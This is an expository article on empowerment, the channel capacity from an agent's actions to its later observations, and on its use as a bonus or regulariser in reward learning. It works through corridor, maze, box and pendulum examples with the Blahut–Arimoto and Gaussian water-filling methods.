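# Empowerment as an Information-Theoretic Regulariser in Reward Learning

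## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. It depends on what the agent can do and how its surroundings respond, not on any goal, task or reward. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes.

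Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general-purpose utility function in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function for each system and task, and they wanted one that could be reused. They summed up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In their examples, a high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and an Othello player does well to keep many moves available.

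Researchers in reinforcement learning have since combined empowerment with reward signals, which do express what somebody wants but are often incomplete or wrong. The effect of adding empowerment depends on details of its definition, which uses some standard terms.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from the consequences of their actions. At each time step the environment is in some state s, for instance the positions of a warehouse robot and of everything around it. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s' with transition probability p(s'|s,a). These probabilities together make up the dynamics. A policy π(a|s) is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward r, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected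 total:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

Nobody can write down the reward for most things people want from a machine, so reward learning infers it from evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations as that evidence. The learner watches somebody act and looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) lists some reasons why this is hard. People act suboptimally by the standard of their own goals, they may not know their goals, and their preferences change.

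Even when the demonstrator is flawless, many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Other ambiguities matter more in practice. Suppose a robot drives to a charger at the end of a corridor. A reward for being at the charger and a reward for being at the end of the corridor both explain the drive, and they lead to different behaviour only if someone moves the charger. Demonstrations in the original corridor can't show which reward is right, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them.

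### Counting in bits

Information theory starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it:

$$H(X)=-\sum_{x}p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and a certainty has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for somebody who knows X. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

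$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|X)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y|x)\log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}$$

We can also measure the ambiguity of demonstrations in bits. A hundred equally likely goals amount to about 6.64 bits of uncertainty. If each goal leads to one of only two observable behaviours, watching the behaviour removes at most 1 bit, however well the person performs it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call this goal-policy aliasing.

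Claude Shannon developed information theory for communication, where a sender transmits X, a receiver gets Y, and a channel p(y|x) describes how the one turns into the other. How much information gets through depends partly on the channel and partly on how the sender uses it. The channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case over all input distributions:

$$C=\max_{p(x)}I(X;Y)$$

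Suppose a panel has two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time. If both buttons are pressed equally often, seeing which lamp lights gives 0.53 bits of information about which button was pressed. If the left button gets 90% of the presses, this falls to 0.21 bits, even though the panel is the same. The panel's capacity is 0.53 bits in both cases, because capacity is the maximum over all possible button frequencies, and pressing both buttons equally often reaches that maximum.

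### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues treated acting as a case of communication. The agent's sequence of actions is the transmitted signal, what its sensor reads afterwards is the received signal, and the environment is the channel between them. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. For an agent in state s with a horizon of K actions, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_K(s)=\max_{w(a|s)}I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{w(a|s)}\sum_{a,\,s'}w(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde a}w(\tilde a|s)\,p(s'|s,\tilde a)}$$

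Here a is a sequence of K actions, s' is the state after the last action, and p(s'|s,a) is the probability that the sequence ends in that state. The source distribution w(a|s) gives the probability of trying each sequence. The denominator is the overall probability of reaching s' when sequences are drawn from w, with ã ranging over all of them. The logarithm compares the probability of s' after sequence a with this overall probability, and the sum averages that comparison.

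The 2005 formula differed in that its output was the agent's sensor reading and it was not conditioned on a starting state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the state-dependent version in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years. This version can be used to compare how empowering different places are. Replacing the sensor reading with the state is harmless only if the agent perceives the whole state. In *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, even indirectly, they will never know about this control, and it adds nothing to their empowerment.

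In a deterministic world the formula reduces to counting. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(S'|A,s) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S'|s), the entropy of the final state. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that, by choosing w so that each reachable state gets the same share. Hence

$$\mathcal{E}_K(s)=\log_2(\text{number of distinct states reachable in } K \text{ actions})$$

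An agent on a long line that must step left or right three times has eight possible sequences of steps. These end in only four places, one or three steps to either side of the start, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Trying all eight sequences equally often would yield only 1.81 bits, because three sequences lead to each of the near places and one to each of the far ones. Under the maximising w, the agent reaches each of the four places with probability 1/4.

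Actions that have no effect add nothing to empowerment. If every sequence leads to the same distribution over s', the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 everywhere and the empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent with a hundred actions and one perceived result has no control. Empowerment is also zero when the surroundings change at random whatever the agent does. The next state may then have high entropy, but none of that entropy comes from the agent's actions. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, so an agent that seeks empowerment avoids death without being told to.

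In worlds between these extremes, actions have some effect, but noise makes it uncertain. Counting no longer works there, so the maximum is computed with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Mutual information is a poor measure of influence because it is symmetric. X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. People who carry umbrellas in the morning see more rain by noon than people who don't, so umbrellas and rain share information, but only because clouds lead people to carry umbrellas and also bring the rain. If a researcher handed out umbrellas by coin toss, the association would disappear. Measuring channel capacity is like handing out the umbrellas by coin toss. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity requires complete control over the input, so they call it causal and mutual information acausal. They imagine an agent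 with "free will" that picks its actions without regard to its surroundings.

For empowerment to measure causal influence, the probabilities p(s'|s,a) must describe what happens when somebody sets the action, not just what tends to accompany it. The maximisation alone does not ensure this. Salge and colleagues accept probabilities from recorded behaviour only if one can rule out a common cause of the action and the resulting state, and any influence of that state on the action. Estimates of empowerment from logs of an agent following its usual policy have to meet that condition.

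Leaving out the starting state causes a related mistake. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that always turns left in one room and always turns right in another. Its action and current state share much information, since each identifies the other. But the agent never varies its action within a room, so the information between action and next state, given the room, is close to zero.

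The maximisation also makes empowerment independent of the agent's policy. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, distinguish the actions an agent takes from the probing sequences in the formula, which it never carries out. An agent driven by empowerment computes the empowerment of each state it could move to next and moves to the one with the highest value. It uses the source distribution w only to compute those values. Empowerment therefore depends on the state, the dynamics and the set of actions, so two agents with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment whatever their policies.

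Effective empowerment drops the maximisation and uses the policy π that the agent follows:

$$I_\pi(A;S'\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_K(s)$$

The inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set of distributions that includes π. In the example of the buttons and lamps, somebody who favours the left button has an effective empowerment of 0.21 bits and an empowerment of 0.53 bits. The term "effective empowerment" comes from Myers and colleagues, who define it more specifically as the discounted sum over time of the information between a person's single action and a state some random number of steps later. They chose this measure because a learning system has samples of the behaviour it observes but none of the behaviour that would achieve the maximum. Belikov calls the one-step form "on-policy empowerment" and uses it as a lower bound.

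A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero there, even if many other actions are available. An expert who always makes the same choice in that state therefore scores lower than a beginner pressing buttons at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising this kind of information the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate. This is less of a problem when the policy π describes a population, or one person whose goals vary, because different goals then lead to different actions from the same state, and that variation contributes information.

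### Scripts, feedback and trajectories

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all K actions in advance. The assistance method in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same form. This form is convenient because one can treat a whole sequence as a single large action, but it leaves out most agents' ability to observe what happened and adjust.

Letting an agent react to what it observes can increase its empowerment. In a small example, a machine sets a hidden switch at random and then shows its position on a lamp. The agent then presses one of two buttons, and the switch determines which button opens the left door and which opens the right. If the agent follows a script that ignores the lamp, either button opens either door with equal probability, so its empowerment over the final door is zero. An agent that looks at the lamp first can choose which door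 to open.

Replacing scripts by closed-loop policies, in which each action may depend on the states so far, requires a change in the measure too. Suppose the agent looks at the lamp and aims for the left and right doors equally often. The button and the door then still share no information, because the right button to press depends on the lamp. And where feedback does create an association between actions and states, some of it reflects the influence of the states on the actions. Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey defined in 1990, deals with both problems:

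$$I(A_{1:K}\to S_{1:K})=\sum_{i=1}^{K}I(A_{1:i};S_i\mid S_{1:i-1})$$

At each step i, directed information measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, given the earlier states. In the example it comes to 1 bit, as it should. Abel and colleagues recall a conservation law under which the total mutual information between actions and states equals the directed information from actions to states plus the corresponding flow from states back to actions. They credit Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 thesis with the closed-loop definition of empowerment, which is the largest directed information that any policy in the allowed class can generate.

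In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. In a deterministic world, feedback doesn't increase the agent's control over the final state, because the agent can already predict everything it would see. Tiomkin and colleagues built a case where feedback makes a large difference. An agent in a grid world stands before a bridge three steps long, with water on both sides and wind that sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The far side offers many more places to go. Action sequences fixed in advance often end in the water, so open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge, and an agent that moves towards higher empowerment stays where it is. With feedback, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge.

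Tiomkin and colleagues measure the mutual information between the final state and everything before it, including the observed states. Unlike the directed information, this measure also counts noise. If a coin lands in the first step and lies there until the end, the measure is 1 bit even for an agent that never touched the coin. They acknowledge that process noise enters, but kept this form because a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

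Empowerment also depends on what counts as the channel's output. Klyubin and colleagues used one reading at the end but noted that the whole sequence of readings could be used instead. For the agent on the line, the final position gives 2 bits and the whole path gives 3, because the eight action sequences produce eight different paths. In the example with the lamp and doors, even a script scores 1 bit when the output is the whole path, because the path includes the lamp and so reveals which button opened the door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information over the full trajectory and observe that it is never smaller than the open-loop or final-state versions. Empowerment figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the horizon, the output and the use of feedback all match.

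### Bonus, regulariser, substitute

Empowerment can stand in several relations to a reward. In the simplest, the reward is known and empowerment is a bonus beside it. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, reproduce an equation of this kind that Felix Leibfried and colleagues published in 2019. With a regularisation weight λ for the bonus, each step is worth

$$R(s,a)+\lambda\log\frac{q(a|s,s')}{\pi(a|s)}$$

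where q is an inverse model, which guesses the action from the states before and after it. The logarithm is large when the transition gives away an action that the policy alone would have left uncertain. For an exact q its average is the one-step effective empowerment of π. The agent thus collects the bonus for varied actions with recognisable results, and λ sets how much reward it will give up for them.

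When a reward has to be learned from demonstrations, several reward functions may explain them equally well. An empowerment term can act as a regulariser by favouring some of these functions over others. Whether this preference is a good one remains open in each case. The definition of empowerment does not include the demonstrator's aims, so a learner could settle on an empowering explanation that is false.

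An assistant can also maximise the empowerment of the person it serves instead of a learned reward. Du and colleagues and Myers and colleagues both take this approach, which doesn't require inferring what the person wants. The assistant clears an obstacle because the person can then reach more places, whichever of them the person had in mind. Salge and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent maximising its own empowerment will not seek out a desired state if that state is not highly empowered. When empowerment is only a bonus, the reward can still favour such a state, but an assistant without a reward has no such correction when the person wants to go somewhere with few exits.

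## A grid world: computing empowerment exactly

All of these uses require knowing the empowerment of each state. In a small world with known dynamics, we can compute it exactly from a table of where every action sequence leads.

### A corridor of five cells

An agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It can move left, move right or stay, and if it moves against an end wall it remains where it is. With a horizon of K = 2, it has 3 × 3 = 9 action sequences from every cell.

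From the middle cell, moving left twice leads to cell 1, moving right twice leads to cell 5, and the other seven sequences end in cells 2, 3 and 4. The corridor is deterministic, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, here log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From cell 1, five of the nine sequences end in cell 1, three end in cell 2, and only moving right twice leads to cell 3. Empowerment there is lower, log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, because the same nine sequences reach only three different cells.

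### A noisy action

Suppose an agent has two actions and a horizon of one step. Action A always leads to state 1, and action B leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The agent's empowerment is less than the 1 bit it would have if it could choose freely between the two states, because it cannot bring about state 2 at will. Computing the exact value means finding the best source distribution w.

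Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published an algorithm for this in 1972. It starts from a guess at w, usually the uniform distribution, and improves it in rounds. Each round begins by computing, for every action sequence a,

$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde a}w(\tilde a|s)\,p(s'|s,\tilde a)}$$

This number measures how distinctive the results of a are. It is zero if a leads to the same distribution over states as the whole mixture does, and its average under w is the mutual information. The round ends with an update:

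$$w_{\text{new}}(a|s)=\frac{w(a|s)\,2^{d(a)}}{z},\qquad z=\sum_{a}w(a|s)\,2^{d(a)}$$

The update shifts probability toward sequences with distinctive results, and the normaliser z makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Salge and colleagues repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the information changes by less than a chosen threshold. They warn that a sequence that starts with zero probability can never gain any, which is a good reason to start from the uniform distribution.

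In the example, uniform probing gives state 1 an overall probability of 0.75 and state 2 a probability of 0.25. So d(A) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415, and d(B) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208. Their average is 0.311 bits. For the update, A gets 0.5 × 2^0.415 = 0.667 and B gets 0.5 × 2^0.208 = 0.577. These add up to z = 1.244, and the new probability of B is 0.577/1.244 = 0.464. Further rounds go the same way:

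| Updates so far | w(B) | d(A) | d(B) | Information (bits) | log₂ z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 | 0.319 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The best source distribution uses B 40% of the time. Without B the agent would always end in state 1 and convey no information, but each use of B adds a coin toss that the agent doesn't control.

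In the limit, w no longer changes, so every sequence still in use must have 2^d(a) = z. The average of d(a), which is the empowerment, is therefore log₂ z. For the noisy agent, z is 1.25, so the empowerment is log₂ 1.25 = 0.322 bits. In the corridor, the algorithm needs only one update, and z equals the number of reachable cells, 5 in the middle and 3 at an end. One can therefore treat z as an effective number of outcomes.

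### A maze

The first published maze, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, is a grid of 10 × 10 cells with walls between some of them. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and it senses its own position. Since nothing in the maze is random, Klyubin and colleagues only had to count the cells within reach. They did so for four horizons:

| Horizon K | Action sequences | Lowest empowerment (bits) | Highest empowerment (bits) |
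|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.58 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.46 | 5.52 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 4.50 | 6.41 |

In five steps, an agent can reach 11 cells from the worst cell and 46 from the best. Klyubin and colleagues also calculated the average length of the shortest path from each cell to all the others, and found that cells with high 10-step empowerment tended to have short average paths. The corridor has the same pattern, since the middle cell is on average 1.5 steps from the others and an end cell is 2.5.

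This is a little surprising, because average distance depends on the whole maze, while empowerment depends only on what lies within K steps. Salge and colleagues review later work by Anthony and colleagues, who found a similar correlation in random networks and in a grid with a movable box, though it did not hold where the box was beyond the agent's horizon. The two measures also differ if a predator enters the maze, because the predator does not change average distance, but empowerment drops to zero once the agent is eaten.

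In 2013 nobody could say in general when empowerment tracks centrality. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) later proved one version of the link in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, giving later time less weight. The policies available from a given starting state form a region in the space of these distributions, and empowerment measures the region's radius. In their version, the agent may react to what it observes and the final state is reached after a random number of steps, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly to the maze's fixed action sequences.

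Ji and colleagues also prove that, in a world with finitely many states, empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later, provided that the reward comes from a distribution that favours no direction in advance. If the distribution favours some direction, an empowered state can offer no adaptation at all. For example, if every possible reward were in cell 1 of the corridor, the middle cell's extra 0.74 bits would be useless.

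### A box, and what the agent senses

For their other experiment in the same paper, Klyubin and colleagues put the agent on an infinite grid without walls. It can reach 2K² + 2K + 1 cells in K steps, wherever it starts. For K = 5 that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. They then added a box that fills one cell and varied two things: whether the agent could push the box, and whether it could sense where the box was. The 5-step empowerment, across starting cells, was:

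| | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks the agent's movement. An agent right beside it loses three of its 61 reachable cells: the box's own cell and the two farthest cells straight behind it, which it can't reach in five steps by going around the box. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises towards the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places and so count as different outcomes. Empowerment then reaches 7.79 bits with five steps, which would take ten steps in an empty grid.

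The formula is the same in all these conditions, and nobody told the agent that boxes matter. The agent's sensor matters as much as the box, because a box that the agent can push but not sense adds nothing to its empowerment, as with the patient's neuron. The map is therefore flat in that condition.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that in deterministic worlds, empowerment over what the agent observes is never greater than empowerment over the state. Each final state produces one reading, so there can't be more readings than states. The two empowerments are equal only if the sensor can distinguish the final states that the best source distribution uses. A sensor for the agent's position can do this when the box is fixed, because the box's position never varies, but not when the box can be pushed. In that case, an agent beside the box loses nearly 2 bits of empowerment.

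The rule assumes that actions affect the sensor reading only through the state of the world. An agent that could write directly to its own sensor might have high observation empowerment but no influence on anything else. Csaky assumes that agents can't do this, but anyone who builds an empowerment bonus into a real system has to design the system to prevent it.

An agent's sensor can also limit its empowerment. In their 2005 companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points and reported which one had the strongest signal. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps (log₂ 41 = 5.36 bits), but a sensor with 20 possible readings can carry at most log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. An evolutionary search for the most empowering sensor reached that limit when the agent was at the source. When the agent was 20 cells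 east and 20 cells north of the source, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits. They then fixed a sensor with 16 readings and evolved the actions instead. Near the source, four actions were enough to reach the maximum of 4 bits.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, repeated the sensor search while moving the agent away from the source one cell at a time. Up to 11 cells away, the best sensors were clusters of points that roughly measured the agent's displacement from the source. From 12 cells on, they were arcs that measured only its direction. The search maximised empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each sampling point, and nothing in that objective specified what the sensors should measure.

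What an agent senses can affect where it stays. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Agents could tell whether a source held food only when standing on it, and elsewhere their readings were equally likely to be right or wrong. An agent that maximised its empowerment over future observations mostly stayed around one source, where it had more control. Another agent, which maximised the variety of its future paths, travelled between the two.

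### The choice of horizon

The corridor shows how much depends on K. Cells 4 and 5 mirror cells 2 and 1:

| Horizon K | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

With one step, cell 2 has the same empowerment as the middle cell, because the agent can move both ways from either. Only K = 2 singles out the middle cell. With four steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so empowerment is the same everywhere. The same would happen in the maze, where Salge and colleagues note that an agent with 100 steps could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, giving it an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits in every cell. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since all-powerful agents find no place better than another. Empowerment is also equal in every state if the sensor records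 every action the agent has taken, because different action sequences then always have different results.

A flat empowerment map gives the agent the same bonus in every state, so adding it to the reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. If the horizon is too short, the agent can't take account of anything beyond it. Klyubin and colleagues point out in the 2008 paper that empowerment in an open grid grows only logarithmically with K, then jumps when an object the agent can manipulate comes within range.

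A longer horizon can't reduce empowerment in a deterministic world where the agent may stay put, but it can in a noisy one. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a grid world in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. Only left and right moves are safe on one colour, and only up and down moves on the other. A wrong move sends the agent somewhere it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. Gregor and colleagues computed exact empowerment for sequences of one to six actions and found that inside the square it fell as the sequences got longer. As on the windy bridge, feedback solved the problem, and agents whose policies reacted to their position learned to cross the square safely.

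### What exactness costs

An agent with |A| actions has |A|^K sequences of length K, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a row of outcome probabilities for each. With noise in the 10 × 10 maze and K = 10, the table for a single starting cell would have 9.8 million rows and 100 columns, and one more step would multiply the number of rows by five. The computation is large even with two actions. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues computed 10-step empowerment for an agent that could push a cart left or right, with a pole hinged to the cart. They followed 1,024 sequences from each of 625 slightly different starting points, or 640,000 runs per state.

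In a deterministic world, the reachable states can be found without listing every action sequence, by extending the set one step at a time and dropping duplicates. Ten steps on an open grid then involve 221 cells instead of millions of sequences. But movable objects multiply the states and may make even this set too large. For such cases, *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) borrows a search rule from game-playing programs. To find which next state leads to the most others, the search concentrates on actions that have already led to new states. The method still needs a complete model of the world, and the evidence for it comes from simulations, with no proof that the rule's mathematical guarantees carry over.

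Simple counting doesn't work when there is noise, so the main way to reduce the computation is to consider fewer sequences. Anthony and colleagues proposed "impoverished" empowerment in 2011. As Salge and colleagues describe it, the agent examines all sequences of moderate length, keeps the few that contribute most to its empowerment, and extends only those. With five actions, keeping 20 of the 3,125 five-step sequences and extending each by five more steps means examining 65,625 sequences instead of 9.8 million. Leaving sequences out cannot raise the capacity, so an exact calculation on the rest gives a lower bound. A little noise helps the selection, because sequences that end far apart overlap less and therefore rank higher than those that end close together.

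Other shortcuts approximate the channel itself. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lists two for continuous variables: random sampling and a linear model with Gaussian noise. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as needing too much computation for a robot to run while it acts. Later methods replace the table with neural networks.

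The algorithm remains practical where the table is small. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies it to text games, estimating outcome probabilities from sampled play and iterating until the information changes by less than a millionth of a bit. This tolerance applies only to the maximisation, and the estimated probabilities in the table may still be wrong. Suppose two actions each lead to a random state out of the same hundred, and we sample each action once. The two results will almost certainly differ, and the algorithm will then compute an empowerment of 1 bit when the true value is zero.

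## A pendulum: empowerment in continuous systems

In a grid world, we can count the outcomes of an agent's actions. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many outcomes, and empowerment has no useful value until we decide how finely to distinguish them.

### Why noise is necessary

Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its sensor reads exactly that number. Each decimal digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and a real number has infinitely many digits, so the capacity is infinite. Salge and colleagues use this channel to show how capacity can be infinite in a continuous world without noise. A sensor with limited resolution would make it finite.

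Unlike a real machine, a simulated pendulum has no noise unless someone adds it. If the agent chooses among five torques three times in a row, its 125 possible sequences will almost always end in 125 slightly different states. Its empowerment is then log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits whether the pendulum is hanging or upright, so the empowerment map is flat.

One remedy is to divide the range into bins and treat all values in a bin as the same outcome, but the bin edges can create artificial differences. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent on a line moves in steps of 0.2 and the bins round its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach two bins and from 1.0 only one, although the line is the same everywhere. Most methods add Gaussian noise to the final state instead.

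*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) shows that when the noise is small and equal in all states, maximising empowerment amounts to maximising the logarithm of the volume of states the agent can reach. Halving the width of this noise adds one bit per state dimension to the empowerment of every state, so the ranking of states stays the same. With more noise, the ranking can change.

### The Gaussian channel

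There is no general formula for the capacity of a continuous channel, so the Gaussian method replaces the real dynamics with a linear approximation whose capacity can be calculated exactly.

It starts by simulating K steps in which the agent does nothing. It then works out how a small change to each action would alter the final state. A push at step r changes the next state by a matrix B_r, and each later step multiplies the change by a matrix A_t, which describes how one state depends on the state before it:

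$$\frac{\partial s_K}{\partial a_r}=A_{K-1}\cdots A_{r+1}B_r$$

These derivatives, placed side by side, form the sensitivity matrix F. For a pendulum with three torques in sequence, F has two rows, for angle and angular velocity, and three columns, one for each torque. The final state is roughly the state the pendulum would have reached by itself, plus Fa, plus noise of variance N in each dimension.

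The method also needs a limit P on the average power of the actions (the sum of their squares). Without one, the agent could make any noise negligible by taking ever larger actions, and the capacity would be infinite again.

Singular value decomposition splits F into separate channels. Each channel pairs a pattern of actions with the direction in which that pattern moves the final state, and the singular value σ_i is the factor by which the dynamics magnify the pattern. What remains is to divide the power among the channels:

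$$\mathcal{E}_K(s)=\max_{\sum_i P_i\le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i^2P_i}{N}\Big),\qquad P_i=\max\!\Big(\mu-\frac{N}{\sigma_i^2},\,0\Big)$$

The rule on the right is called water-filling because it works like pouring an amount P of water into a tank with an uneven floor, whose height in section i is N/σ_i². The water fills the deepest section first, and μ is the final water level. Both Salge and colleagues and *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) write σ_i where the formula should have σ_i², so their σ_i must denote the squared singular value.

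Take singular values of 2 and 1, with N = 1 and P = 1. The floor heights are 1/4 and 1. If both sections hold water, then (μ − 0.25) + (μ − 1) = 1, so μ = 1.125. The powers are 0.875 and 0.125, and the capacity is

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+4\times0.875)+\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.125)=1.085+0.085=1.17\text{ bits}$$

An equal split would give 1.08 bits. With a total power of 0.75 or less, the weaker channel would get nothing.

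The power limit can also change which of two states is more empowered. With P = 1, a second state whose singular values are both 1.5 has 1.09 bits, less than the first. With P = 10, it has 3.61 bits and the first has 3.49. The largest singular value matters most when power is scarce, but the others count too as power grows. P and N enter the formula only as the ratio P/N, so changing the noise can also reverse the ranking.

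The method is fast because its slowest step is decomposing one fairly small matrix. But the linear approximation becomes less accurate with larger actions or longer time steps, and Salge and colleagues note that it blurs sudden changes, such as a movable box coming within reach. They also point out that a limit on average power is a poor model of many motors, which have a fixed maximum instead.

### Swinging up without a reward

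The best-known pendulum experiments use a different approximation. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, simulated a one-metre, one-kilogram pole with a motor at the hinge. The motor could exert at most 5 newton-metres, but holding the pole horizontal would take 9.81, so the agent had to swing the pole back and forth to build up enough energy to get it upright.

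The agent knew the equations of motion. Every 0.2 seconds it chose one of five torques, and it measured empowerment over three such choices. Jung and colleagues added noise to the angle and the angular velocity, with standard deviations of 0.1 rad and 0.1 rad/s, and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on random samples of the outcomes. At each step the agent applied the torque that led to the next state with the highest empowerment.

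Starting from the hanging position, the agent swung the pole up and kept it balanced, although its objective did not include the upright position. Jung and colleagues also computed the optimal policy for an objective that explicitly penalised time away from upright, and it behaved almost identically. The agent's greedy rule also kept a simulated bicycle from falling over, from a wide range of starting angles, and brought an acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, into a handstand.

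In another experiment, the agent learned the pendulum's dynamics from its own experience and settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that received the explicit cost, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space, but then performed somewhat better on that cost. The difference in speed overstates the advantage of empowerment, because the empowerment agent used a smooth model that generalised from a few samples, while RMAX had to visit its grid cells one by one and also discover the cost.

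In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues got the same behaviour with the Gaussian method. With a torque limit of 1 newton-metre and a horizon of half a second, their pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, and the torques then became very small. Their controller also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a moving cart.

### Why the top scores high

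The weak motor can produce a wider range of outcomes from the top because gravity there carries the pole further in the direction of a push, whereas near the bottom it pulls the pole back and undoes part of the push. For the one-metre pole, without friction, a small deviation from upright grows like sinh(ωt) and a small deviation from hanging swings like sin(ωt), with ω = √(g/l) = 3.13 per second. After 0.6 seconds, a push that adds 0.1 radians per second has therefore shifted the angle by 0.10 radians near the top but only 0.03 near the bottom.

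Tiomkin and colleagues relate this to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances grow. In their account, an agent that maximises empowerment seeks the states most sensitive to its own actions. It balances the pole because it would lose that sensitivity if the pole fell.

The argument depends on where the noise enters. If all the noise came from the motor, the dynamics would magnify it exactly as much as they magnify the torques. The singular values would then cancel in the linear approximation, and the top would have no advantage over the bottom as long as the motor could affect both angle and velocity from either position. Tiomkin and colleagues warn that noise in the dynamics reshapes the map and changes behaviour, and they consider observation noise essential for comparing states.

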